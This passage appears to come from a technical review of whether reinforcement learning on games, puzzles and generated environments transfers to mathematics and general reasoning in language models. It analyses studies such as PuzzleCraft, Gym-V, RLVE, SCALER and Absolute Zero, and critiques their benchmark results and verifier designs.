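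The method also leaves little room for such gains, because the policy never writes any reasoning that training could improve. At each step the game offers a list of allowed actions, such as "pick up the tomato". A program computes the probability the model assigns to each phrase and chooses an action according to those probabilities, which training then adjusts. Tan and colleagues describe GLAM, a 2023 method by Carta and colleagues, as working in much the same way with simpler actions. Such experiments therefore provide little evidence about RLVR, in which the policy may write thousands of words before it answers.

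### Puzzle skills that stop at the next puzzle

Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of narrowness in *PuzzleCraft*. They made three kinds of puzzle from ordinary photographs and trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, on each. In Jigsaw the model puts shuffled tiles back in place, in PatchFit it picks the piece missing from a picture, and in Rotation it names the angle by which a picture has been turned. The table gives scores out of 100.

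| Training | Jigsaw | PatchFit | Rotation | Average of nine outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 21.2 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| Jigsaw | 36.7 | 21.7 | 33.9 | 67.8 |
| PatchFit | 17.9 | 62.6 | 51.8 | 64.8 |
| Rotation | 25.6 | 20.9 | 70.8 | 67.2 |
| All three | 36.8 | 48.6 | 83.2 | 67.0 |

Training on one puzzle never helped noticeably with another, and Jigsaw training lowered the Rotation score by 19 points. Yet the model trained on Jigsaw gained the most on outside benchmarks of visual questions and mathematics with diagrams. Transfer between puzzles is therefore a poor predictor of transfer to useful tasks.

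Most of the Jigsaw model's gain on the six outside benchmarks of visual questions, however, made up for the drop that the reasoning prompt had caused in the untrained model's score. The untrained model averaged 74.9 when it answered directly but 72.9 when the prompt asked it to reason first. The Jigsaw model averaged 75.2 without reasoning and 75.7 with it, 2.8 points above the untrained model's score with reasoning.

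In mathematics, jigsaw training raised the MathVision score from 23.7 to 30.9 but left the MathVerse score almost unchanged at 56.7. VL-Rethinker, a model trained on curated questions with known answers, reached 67.3 on MathVerse.

*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer among four games that a model plays from images over many turns. Two of them were FrozenLake, in which the player crosses an icy grid without falling into a hole, and 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles so that equal ones merge. Training on FrozenLake raised the FrozenLake score from 0.3 to 97.7 but lowered the 2048 score by 2.7, from 0.2 to −2.5. That loss is substantial, since training on 2048 itself raised the 2048 score by only 6.0.

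The other 11 combinations of one training game and a different test game all showed gains. Minesweeper training raised the FrozenLake score from 0.3 to 45.3, and FrozenLake training raised the score on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from 5.5 to 14.1. With scores this close to zero before training, the model could probably barely play either game, so some of the gain may come from learning to give legal moves.

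Meng and colleagues ran a larger version with six categories of one-step visual problems, such as graphs, logic and geometry. Of the 30 pairings of a training category with a different test category, 25 showed gains and five showed losses. Three of the losses, including the largest (3.4 points on puzzles), followed training on geometry. Training on graph problems raised even the graph score by just 0.1 points, so many of the differences are too small to interpret. All the test tasks belong to the same collection, so neither experiment shows whether the skills carry over to mathematics or programming.

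### The direction of transfer

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a section titled "Puzzle and Logic are Largely Domain-Specific", which seems to settle the matter in favour of Yu and colleagues. The study trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on 5,000 problems from each of four subjects. The logic problems were all of one type, in which the solver works out who is lying, while the puzzles were of 36 types. The table gives the change in percentage points on each test.

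| Trained on | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The heading describes the two columns on the right, where training on mathematics or science did little for logic and puzzles, so a model has to practise those directly. The two lower rows contradict Yu and colleagues' claim about the opposite direction, from games to other reasoning. Training on a single type of logic problem raised the mathematics score nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

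But much of that gain is probably not mathematical skill. In these runs, the model started at about 40% on MATH-500 and reached 66.3% after mathematics training. Liu and colleagues measured the same model at 73.4% on the same problems before any of this training. The difference presumably comes from the prompt, the length limit or the way the program extracts answers. Under a strict set-up, a model can score much higher by learning to finish its answer in the expected form, whatever the subject of the training problems.

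The science scores support the same conclusion. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The model began at around 10% and reached 19.6% after mathematics training, still below chance. Only the models trained on science (36.9%) and on puzzles (29.2%) ended above 25%.

Yang and colleagues also found that training a mathematics-trained model on puzzles lowered its mathematics score from 82.8% to 78.8%. Further training on logic lowered it by only 0.6 points.

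### Self-play on three small games

Liu and colleagues reported the largest gains from actual games. Their models played tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple bargaining game. Each model played both sides, and at the end of each game the winner got 1 and the loser −1, or both got 0 for a draw.

The two sides are not equally strong. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player has an advantage. The team therefore keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward in each match. If first players average +0.2 and second players −0.2, a win worth +1 counts for 0.8 when the policy moved first and 1.2 when it moved second. Without this correction, the policy's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

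The next table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The middle column shows each model's score after the team trained it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
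| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

These gains on real benchmarks came from games that contain no benchmark problems, so they are evidence that game skills can generalise. But the first three models are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had that training, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4.

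Training on poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, which accounts for 9.4 of the 10.5 points gained. The game has only three cards, so playing it more plausibly brings out abilities the model already had than teaches it that much mathematics. It would do this by getting the model into the habit of reasoning through a problem and then committing to an answer.

The results on the games themselves fit this explanation. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 18.7% of its matches across six games, and self-play on three of them raised its win rate to 59.5%. But an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without this self-play.

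Liu and colleagues offer a more ambitious explanation, that the games teach patterns of thought. They had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through problems case by case in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. For example, it compared folding with calling in poker and tried n = 0, 1, 2 and so on in an equation. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for it. The habits appear in both settings, but this doesn't show that the games taught them, since training on almost anything might make a base model reason more methodically.

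The improvement depended on the opponent. Training against a random player collapsed, and training against fixed models gave smaller gains on the benchmarks than self-play. The team treats the random player as similar to a random reward, but the comparison is loose, because the policy's moves still affect whether it beats a random player. The main results include no model trained on mathematics, so they cannot show whether a model learns more or less from games than from the usual mathematics problems.

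### From puzzles to olympiad mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, report a larger gain on much harder problems. They took a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and trained it on four grid-based logic puzzles, with no mathematics. The share of OlymMATH-Hard's 100 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

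The original model solved none of the puzzles, so reinforcement learning would have had no correct solutions to reinforce. The team first used supervised training to teach the model to imitate correct puzzle solutions by DeepSeek Reasoner, a stronger model. Starting from the resulting model, they ran reinforcement learning twice, once with the ordinary puzzle reward and once with a bonus for unusual solutions. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

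| Model | OlymMATH-Hard, one attempt | OlymMATH-Hard, 32 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After imitation | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| Or reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

On OlymMATH-Hard, 7 of the 20 points came from imitation and 13 from reinforcement learning with the bonus. On AIME 2025, most of the gain came from imitation, which raised the single-attempt score by 17.6 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning added 2.6.

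The imitation stage used no mathematics problems, but its teacher reasons well about mathematics. The original model almost never checked its results when solving OlymMATH problems. After it imitated the teacher's puzzle solutions, it checked its work about four times per solution. The model may have picked up this habit from the teacher's style rather than from the puzzles themselves. Testing this would require training the same model on the same teacher's answers about another subject.

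The reinforcement stage is better evidence about the puzzles themselves, but its effect is uncertain. Of the 100 problems, 20 were solved by both reinforcement runs, 16 only by the run with the bonus, and 9 only by the ordinary run. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The scores for a single attempt barely changed, all falling between 1.5% and 3.2%. A policy that succeeds once in 32 attempts can learn from further training, but it does not yet solve problems reliably.

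The bonus depends on a frozen copy of the model from the end of the imitation stage. For each correct solution, a program finds the 100 tokens to which this copy assigns the lowest probability and averages how improbable they are. It then compares these averages across correct solutions to the same puzzle, adding up to 0.2 to the reward for more unusual solutions and subtracting up to 0.2 for more predictable ones. Wrong solutions get no bonus, so the policy cannot earn reward by writing nonsense.

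### A hundred games against a hundred problems

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between games and ordinary training problems. They rebuilt several hundred games as grids of text characters and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of them. They used the same settings to train separate copies on 100 mathematics problems from DeepMath and on 100 coding problems.

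They then tested all the models on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and exercises. The model trained on games solved 63.48%, compared with 62.29% for the model trained on mathematics, 58.98% for the one trained on code and 56.04% for the untrained model.

The lead over mathematics is 1.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 2.02. But the interval accounts only for the choice of test problems and randomness in the models' answers. The team trained each model once, and a second run could easily change a score by a point.

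The ranking also depends on the token limit and on how attempts are scored. The figures above are for answers of up to 32,000 tokens. With limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, the mathematics model was ahead, and at 16,000 the difference was inconclusive. The mathematics model also had a slight, inconclusive lead at 32,000 tokens when a problem counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

The comparison is also uneven, because each of the 100 games generates new situations whenever the policy plays, while the 100 mathematics problems never change. Each training step used 1,024 rollouts, so if the mathematics run lasted 100 steps like the game run, the policy attempted each problem about 1,000 times. Its training reward on mathematics rose quickly and then levelled off, as one would expect once it could solve most of the problems. The team used only about one in a thousand of DeepMath's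 problems, so the result does not show that games beat a mathematics set of normal size. It does fit the claim that games scale more easily, since 100 games supplied more useful practice than 100 fixed problems.

Some of the gain over the untrained model may come from shorter answers. The untrained model hit the 32,000-token limit on 22.6% of its attempts, compared with 6.5% for the model trained on games. If a little under half of the answers that now finished in time were correct, they would account for the whole 7.4-point gain. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that mathematics and code training also reduced the number of cut-off answers, so shorter answers alone cannot explain the differences between the three kinds of training.

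Reasoning Gym also resembles the training material, since one of its categories is games and others involve graphs and grids of symbols. Game training did raise the score on the 23 kinds of task outside the games category from 48.5% to 58.1% at the 8,000-token limit, but results on established mathematics and programming tests would be more persuasive evidence of transfer.

On 183 problems from recent mathematics competitions, the model scored 78.6% before game training and 78.4% after. The 95% interval for the change runs from −2.5 to +2.2 points, so a gain as large as the one on Reasoning Gym is very unlikely. On software tasks, the score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on SWE-bench Verified and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on part of SWE-bench Pro, but neither change is statistically clear.

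The less a model has already learned to use its abilities, the more it seems to gain from games. Qwen3.5-4B solved 85% of the 2026 AIME problems before it played any games, and game training did not measurably improve its competition mathematics. The DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason gained 1.4 points from self-play, while base models gained 8 to 10.5. If this pattern holds, games may substitute for the early part of reasoning training but add little to the later part, when hard mathematics problems run short.

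Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite two other studies as evidence of transfer. In ViGaL, models that learned to play visual arcade games improved on questions that combine images with mathematics or other subjects. In lmgame-Bench, training on Sokoban or Tetris improved results on other games, on planning problems and on a simulated shopping site. Planning and shopping resemble games in that each action changes the model's next input, so transfer to them is less surprising than transfer to mathematics.

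### Why a skill might stay narrow

One explanation for poor transfer is that tasks with few rules allow shortcuts. Meng and colleagues suggest that their geometry tasks transferred poorly because many require finding only one quantity, such as an area, which the model can learn to read off the picture. They think their "cognition" tasks transferred well because these require a variety of skills.

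Their figures support only the first part. They rank the categories by adding up the gains from each, including its gain on its own test. Cognition then comes first with 33.1 points and geometry last with 17.1. Without those own-test gains, geometry is still last with 10.5, but cognition drops to fifth of six with 16.4. The second ranking is a little unfair to cognition, since most of the other categories gained most on its test. But neither ranking is strong evidence that variety within a category is what matters.

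Another explanation is that the policy learns a default strategy and applies it where it does not work. FrozenLake rewards cautious steps from one square to the next, while a single move in 2048 shifts the whole board. Meng and colleagues think this mismatch accounts for the drop in performance on 2048. It may also explain why Jigsaw training lowered the Rotation score by 19 points. If the policy learned only shortcuts, narrow training would fail to improve other tasks, but a misapplied strategy could make performance on them worse. Neither team examined the model's play closely enough to confirm this explanation.

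Yang and colleagues instead suggest an explanation based on pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Qwen3-4B-Base's pretraining text probably included a lot of mathematics and few puzzles. Almost any reinforcement learning could then bring out the model's mathematical skills, while puzzle skills would have to come from practice. This hypothesis fits their table well, and it also fits the self-play results. There, OctoThinker, a version of Llama with extra training on mathematical text, gained 8.0 points and the ordinary Llama gained 2.0, although the ordinary Llama had also had instruction training.

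If the hypothesis is right, the usual way of talking about transfer is misleading, because a large gain in mathematics after puzzle training would depend mostly on what the model had read beforehand. The same puzzles might not help at all with a subject that was rare in its pretraining text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this cause from others, such as overlap between the subjects.

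Maniparambil and colleagues found that reinforcement learning itself may narrow a skill. They trained a classifier to label each passage of a solution by what it does, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. During ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles, the policy came to compute and check in longer chains and changed approach less often. On OlymMATH problems, hypotheses fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08.

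Backtracking less makes sense on puzzles where the first approach usually works, because trying alternatives wastes effort. On hard mathematics, the first approach often fails. The bonus for unusual solutions restored backtracking to its earlier level, and the team credits this for the extra problems the model solved. But of the 24 successful attempts at the 16 problems that only this model solved, just three contained the recovery patterns the team was looking for, so backtracking doesn't explain the other 21.

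### How far mathematics training carries

There is little evidence that mathematics skills transfer better than game skills, although mathematics is the obvious comparison when game skills are called "too specialized". In experiments by Yang and colleagues, mathematics training added less to the science score than training on any other subject did, although most of those scores are too close to guessing to mean much. It added 9.0 points on the logic test, compared with 12.8 from puzzle training, and only 3.8 on the puzzle test.

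Training on mathematics can also weaken other skills. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA. Further training on mathematics lowered its score to 25.4%, the level of guessing. Training on mathematics first and science second produced a score of 40.8%. Puzzle or logic training after science lowered the score by only 0.8 points.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that training on 100 mathematics problems added 6.3 points on Reasoning Gym and training on 100 coding problems added 2.9, compared with 7.4 for games. Mathematics training therefore does carry over to other kinds of reasoning, and roughly as far as game training does in the one comparison that used the same settings for both. Maniparambil and colleagues describe the wider literature as divided, with some studies finding broad gains from mathematics training and others finding that training in one field mainly improves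 skill in that field.

The narrowness that Yu and colleagues attribute to games therefore looks more like a general property of training on one kind of problem. Training on mathematics has a clear advantage only on mathematics itself. That advantage matters in practice because many developers want mathematical skill, but this skill is not the same as generalizable reasoning.

### What a convincing test would need

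A fair comparison would give games and mathematics the same amount of computation, enough problems that training doesn't run out of them, and a difficulty suited to the policy. Yang and colleagues used 5,000 problems per subject, which is closer to enough than 100.

Training on games can also raise a model's test score without improving its reasoning, if the untrained model's answers were often cut off or put in the wrong place and training fixes this. Researchers can reduce the problem by showing the untrained model a few worked examples, giving every model ample room to answer, and reporting how many answers were cut off. They could also do a separate training run that rewards the model only for answering in the right format. If training on the game improves scores more than this run does, the extra improvement is more likely to come from better reasoning.

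A run with random rewards would test whether winning matters. The policy would play the same games with the same prompts, but a coin toss would decide who gets the reward. Yang, Creus Castanyer, Jeddi and their colleagues especially need this control because they trained only Qwen models, which can improve even with random rewards. The results from Llama and OLMo are more informative about whether winning matters, but the Llama gain was small.

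Judging small differences requires repeated training runs. Yang and colleagues' four runs started from the same model, but after one step their scores on MATH-500 ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%. With that much variation, a one-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference when each condition was run only once.

Transfer experiments should test models on new competition problems and programming tasks as well as puzzles. They should use models that can already reason, because those are the models developers need new problems for. If training starts with imitation of a stronger model, researchers should also train a second copy to imitate that same model on material unrelated to games. Otherwise they could easily mistake the benefit of imitating a stronger model for the benefit of the game.

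## Training trials of generated environments

Once a programmer has written the rules of a game, a policy can practice on it without limit. The same design works for tasks that are not games, and several teams have trained models this way. In the newest trials, a language model writes the rules instead of a programmer, or the policy generates its own problems.

### How an environment keeps pace with the policy

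In RLVE, Zeng and colleagues combine a text template, a problem generator and a verifier. A whole number d, starting at 0, sets the difficulty of the generated problem.

In the sorting environment, the list at level d has about 3 × 1.1^d numbers, which is 3 at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20. If the policy's answer matches the correctly sorted list in x of N positions, the verifier gives a reward of (x/N)¹⁰. For a list of 20, an answer with two numbers swapped has 18 matches and earns 0.35, while one with half the positions right earns only 0.001. An answer of the wrong length scores −0.5, and one that isn't a list scores −1.

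The difficulty rises by a simple rule:

1. The program draws each problem's level at random from a window of levels, which at first contains only level 0.
2. It tracks how often the policy succeeds at the highest level in the window.
3. After about eight problems' worth of attempts at that level, it checks the success rate. If the rate is at least 90%, the window gains a new top level. The count then restarts.
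4. When the window covers more than four levels, the program drops the lowest.

A threshold of 90% keeps the problems fairly easy. At that success rate, a group of eight rollouts has a 43% chance of being entirely correct, in which case the model learns nothing from it. The adaptive rule also never lowers the difficulty. But it needs no tuning, and it did well against fixed difficulty when Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. With levels fixed at 0 and 1, the policy mastered all the problems and had no useful ones left. With levels from 0 to 100, most problems were too hard. A fixed range of 0 to 20 matched the test exactly, which a designer could not normally arrange, but the adaptive rule still did about as well or better.

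The advantage is clearer with many environments, because "level 5" means something different in each. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments together, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12, so some environments had never left the easiest level, and no single fixed range would have suited them all.

### What Reasoning Gym training carried over

Reasoning Gym, which Creus Castanyer and colleagues used to test game training, also supplies training problems. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) describe over 100 generators with verifiers, in categories such as algebra, algorithms, logic, graphs and games. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time and tested it on others.

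Training on algorithmic tasks raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised the algebra score to 45.6% but lowered the score on ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, from 6.5% to 4.3%. The algebra and geometry gains are large for categories the model was not trained on. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting, since the training reward included a bonus for the right format and the geometry score, which started near zero, had room to rise this way.

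Results on outside benchmarks were weaker. After training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry exercises, the Qwen model improved from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 45.1% to 46.2%. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K, well within the margin of error. Random rewards also raise MATH scores in Qwen models but barely change them in Llama models, so these results are weak evidence that the exercises themselves helped.

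Stojanovski and colleagues also tested gradually increasing the difficulty during training, using a task in which the model spells words backwards. One policy began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones when its performance passed 70%. It learned faster than a policy that was trained on all lengths from the start, and performed better at the end of training, even on the longest words.

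### Four hundred hand-built environments

Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments by hand from programming contests, mathematical operations, optimization problems, classical algorithms, logic puzzles and NP-complete problems. In one, adapted from a Chinese informatics olympiad, the policy has to count the orderings of the numbers 1 to N that come after a given ordering and that bubble sort can sort with the smallest possible number of swaps. It has to do this without running any code.

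To test these environments on a model that had stopped improving, the team started from ProRL-1.5B-v2. Its developers had trained it for over 20,000 hours on H100 chips, using about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic, science and instruction following. About 1,100 more hours of training on the 400 environments raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49 points.

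This experiment is the best evidence so far that generated environments can help after a model has exhausted an ordinary problem set. The improvement is unlikely to come from learning to present answers properly, because the model had already had a lot of the same kind of training. But the comparison changes both the problems and the way their difficulty adjusts. A fresh set of ordinary problems might also have helped, and the experiment did not include a run with one.

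A second experiment does compare the 400 environments with a different problem set, DeepMath-103K. The team trained OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned from worked solutions but had no reinforcement learning for reasoning, on one or the other for the same number of steps. The version trained on the environments scored about two points higher on average. DeepMath contains only mathematics, so the version trained on it was at a disadvantage on the programming and logic tests. The two versions scored about the same on the AIME, which is notable because the environments contain no competition mathematics.

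### Why variety mattered more than volume

Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each larger set included the smaller ones, and the training setup was otherwise identical. All four models scored higher on the test environments when trained on more environments.

Even one environment generates as many problems as the training can use, so a shortage of problems can't explain the result. But those problems are all of one kind. When a policy that has learned to sort eight numbers moves on to nine, it applies the same procedure for longer. It may also learn habits that suit only that task. The model trained on FrozenLake apparently carried such habits into 2048. With 256 environments, a habit that works in only one of them earns little reward overall.

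Other trials mostly had similar results. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) kept the total at about 16,000 problems and varied the number of environments that supplied them. The model scored 71.2% on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks, with 25 environments, 69.9% with 100 and 75.2% with 400. Each score comes from one random choice of environments, which may explain the dip at 100. *SCALER*, a 2026 project that converts contest problems into environments, found that results improved as the number of environments rose from 8 to 64, 512 and 2,739. For software tasks, the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes daVinci-Env, a set of more than 45,000 environments. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose steadily each time the number of environments was multiplied.

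The number of environments is still a crude measure of variety. In *Reasoning Core*, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) object that collections like Reasoning Gym are full of puzzles and templates, such as counting the legs in a list of animals. They offer fewer, broader tasks, such as planning with randomly invented actions, first-order logic and systems of equations, and check answers with theorem provers, planning programs and algebra software. One problem gives the equations X1 + 13 = 0 and X3 − 21 = 0 and asks for X2. The correct answer is "Multiple solutions", because the equations don't constrain X2.

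Lacombe and colleagues measured how well GPT-5 solved their problems but trained no model on them. One broad task could plausibly be as useful for training as many narrow ones, so that comparison still has to be made.

There are other reasons for caution about the RLVE result. The same people built the 50 test environments and the training environments, and the instructions in both share a style. All four models are Qwen models or are derived from them, and the largest has 7 billion parameters. With a fixed training budget, adding environments leaves less practice in each. Each of the 400 environments also took expert work, so if progress depends on adding more, the labour saved on writing problems goes into building generators and verifiers instead.

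### Environments written by language models

In 2025, Zeng and colleagues tried having language models write the environments. They decided that writing them by hand was worth the effort because the models had trouble writing unambiguous templates, generators that efficiently produced valid and varied problems, and verifiers that handled the many ways a policy can answer. In particular, the models often failed to come up with tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. These attempts were preliminary, and the team reports no failure rates.

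Within months, two projects had trained models on environments that language models wrote. He, Weir and colleagues collected about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, write eight environments for each. Claude then reviewed the environments in two stages. It first checked that each had a verifier that needs no reference answer, or a task that is easy for a program but hard by hand, and then checked sample questions for ambiguity and loopholes. Environments that failed got one revision.

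The last filter dropped environments where a higher difficulty setting didn't lower Claude's success rate. This removed tasks that Claude always or never solved. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 remained.

One survivor shows a grid of numbers and asks for the cheapest path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. In the sample grid

2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2

always stepping to the smaller neighbour costs 25, but going straight down and then right costs 24. The verifier finds the minimum with a short standard algorithm, so its answer doesn't depend on whether Claude could solve the puzzle by reasoning.

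*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) started from 4,973 programming-contest problems that already had correct solutions. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, wrote only the generators, and the contest solutions supplied the answers. The pipeline kept problems with a single correct output and checked each generator for breadth and depth. The breadth check required several independent solutions to agree on inputs of many sizes. The depth check required repeated inputs of the same size to lead to varied outputs, so that the policy couldn't earn reward by repeating one answer. This left 2,739 environments.

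During training, 64 of the environments are active at a time. The difficulty can fall as well as rise, whereas under the RLVE rule it can only rise. The program replaces an environment once the policy stops making progress in it.

### Gains from model-written environments

After He, Weir and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its score rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 9.8% to 14.0% on the 2024 AIME. In a fairer comparison, where both models saw three worked examples before each question, the gain on Big-Bench Hard shrank from 9.3 points to 2.8, with the untrained model scoring 70.4% and the trained one 73.2%. Many of the keywords also came from showing Claude problems from Big-Bench Hard, so the topics weren't independent of the test. On a harder version of that benchmark, the score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, but always giving the most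 common answer for each task scores 13.1%.

The same study compared three kinds of reward. Training with rewards from verifiers led to a score of 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, compared with 74.9% for answer keys that Claude computed by writing and running code, and 68.8% for answer keys that Claude worked out in prose. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from using a program, whether to check answers or to compute them. On the harder benchmark, the three methods performed about equally.

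Xu, Xiao and colleagues compared their environments with those from RLVE and with two fixed problem sets. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics.

| Source of training problems | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| MATH | 38.9 | 52.0 |
| DeepMath-103K | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| RLVE, 400 hand-built environments | 37.8 | 53.5 |
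| SCALER, 2,739 converted problems | 40.2 | 54.3 |

Training on any of the four sources gives most of the gain, as one would expect with a base model. The differences between sources are small, but three runs of the smaller model on SCALER's environments averaged 40.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so SCALER's lead over the fixed sets is probably real. Training the 4-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps took about 960 chip-hours on these environments and 490 on DeepMath, mainly because the model wrote longer answers on the environments. With equal computation, the lead might shrink or vanish.

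Environments with almost no hand-written parts did at least as well as 400 that experts built. This is a substantial change from the failed attempts of 2025, although it required nearly seven times as many environments and a stock of contest problems that people had already solved.

### How often the checks are right

Neither project measured how often its verifiers are wrong. He, Weir and colleagues report that the verifiers seldom crash after filtering, which is a much weaker claim. A verifier with one rule missing can run without crashing and still accept every answer that breaks only that rule. Their difficulty filter would also miss this error, as long as scores still fell as problems got harder.

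SCALER's answers are probably more reliable, since they come from contest solutions that must agree with each other. But a correct answer doesn't guarantee a worthwhile problem. One contest task gives a list of numbers and lets the solver flip the signs of a stretch at the start and then of a stretch at the end, to make the total as large as possible. Negative numbers make this difficult. The generator that Xu, Xiao and colleagues print draws only positive numbers, so the best move is to flip nothing, and the solver only has to add the numbers.

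Another printed generator has a similar fault. The task is to raise some of a song's notes by one so that the song has as many different notes as possible. The generator never repeats a note, so the answer is always the number of notes. The depth check should have rejected this environment, because every song of the same length has the same answer. Both generators would also crash at the higher difficulty levels, where they have to draw more distinct numbers than their range contains. The printed code may be a simplified version of what the team ran. If it is accurate, the checks accepted environments from which a model can learn very little.

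Simulated websites are harder to build than puzzles. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in unfiltered, model-written web environments could be completed. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed workflow faults that blocked the task. Policies trained on the raw environments did poorly because faults in the environments caused many of their failures. Filtering out the broken tasks improved training.

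A common safeguard is to require a working solution. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) has a model write the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for command-line tasks together, and keeps a task only if the solution passes the tests. This rules out impossible tasks but doesn't show that the tests reject wrong solutions. Because the same model wrote the reference solution and the tests, both could reflect the same misreading of the task. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts a synthetic environment as correct only if its tasks can be carried out, have valid solutions and come with reliable verifiers. The pipelines above do much more to establish that tasks can be carried out and solved than that their verifiers are reliable.

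A faulty verifier in an environment repeats its mistake on every problem the generator makes. Using many environments limits the damage because one bad verifier among 400 affects only a small part of training. SCALER's replacement rule also helps by retiring an environment after five consecutive steps without success or at the maximum difficulty. This should remove verifiers that reject or accept everything, at least until the program draws them again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-4.6 are also well behind current models, which should make fewer of these errors.

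### Problems that the policy sets itself

The next step is to let the model in training invent the problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model in two roles, as proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. Suppose the program adds up the squares of the even numbers in a list. For the input [1, 2, 3, 4] the output is 20. From such a triple the system makes three kinds of problem:

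- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given examples of inputs and outputs, write the program.

The correct answer to each problem comes from running a program, so the proposer can't supply a wrong one, and programs that crash are discarded. The proposer's reward controls the difficulty of the problems. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 1 − s, except when the solver always fails or always succeeds. The reward is then 0, so the proposer gains nothing from impossible or trivial problems.

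The reward formula doesn't prevent pointless problems. A program could scramble a number through many steps of arithmetic and report only the last digit. A solver that guessed would be right about one time in ten, and the proposer would earn 0.9 because the formula doesn't distinguish luck from skill.

The results were nevertheless good for 2025. Training without any mathematics problems raised the average mathematics score of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The overall gain for models specialised for code grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The method still relies on people in one respect, because every problem has to be something Python can run.

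R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced the same year, removes that limit and most of the protection it gave. One copy of the model poses questions in ordinary language, and another, the solver, answers each several times. The solver's most common answer becomes the answer key. If a question makes no sense, its key is still whichever answer the solver gives most often, and training then reinforces that answer. The system drops questions on which the solver's answers show no agreement, but agreement is only indirect evidence that a question is valid. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes R-Zero's self-play as ungrounded and adds a few human-written examples to steer the questions.

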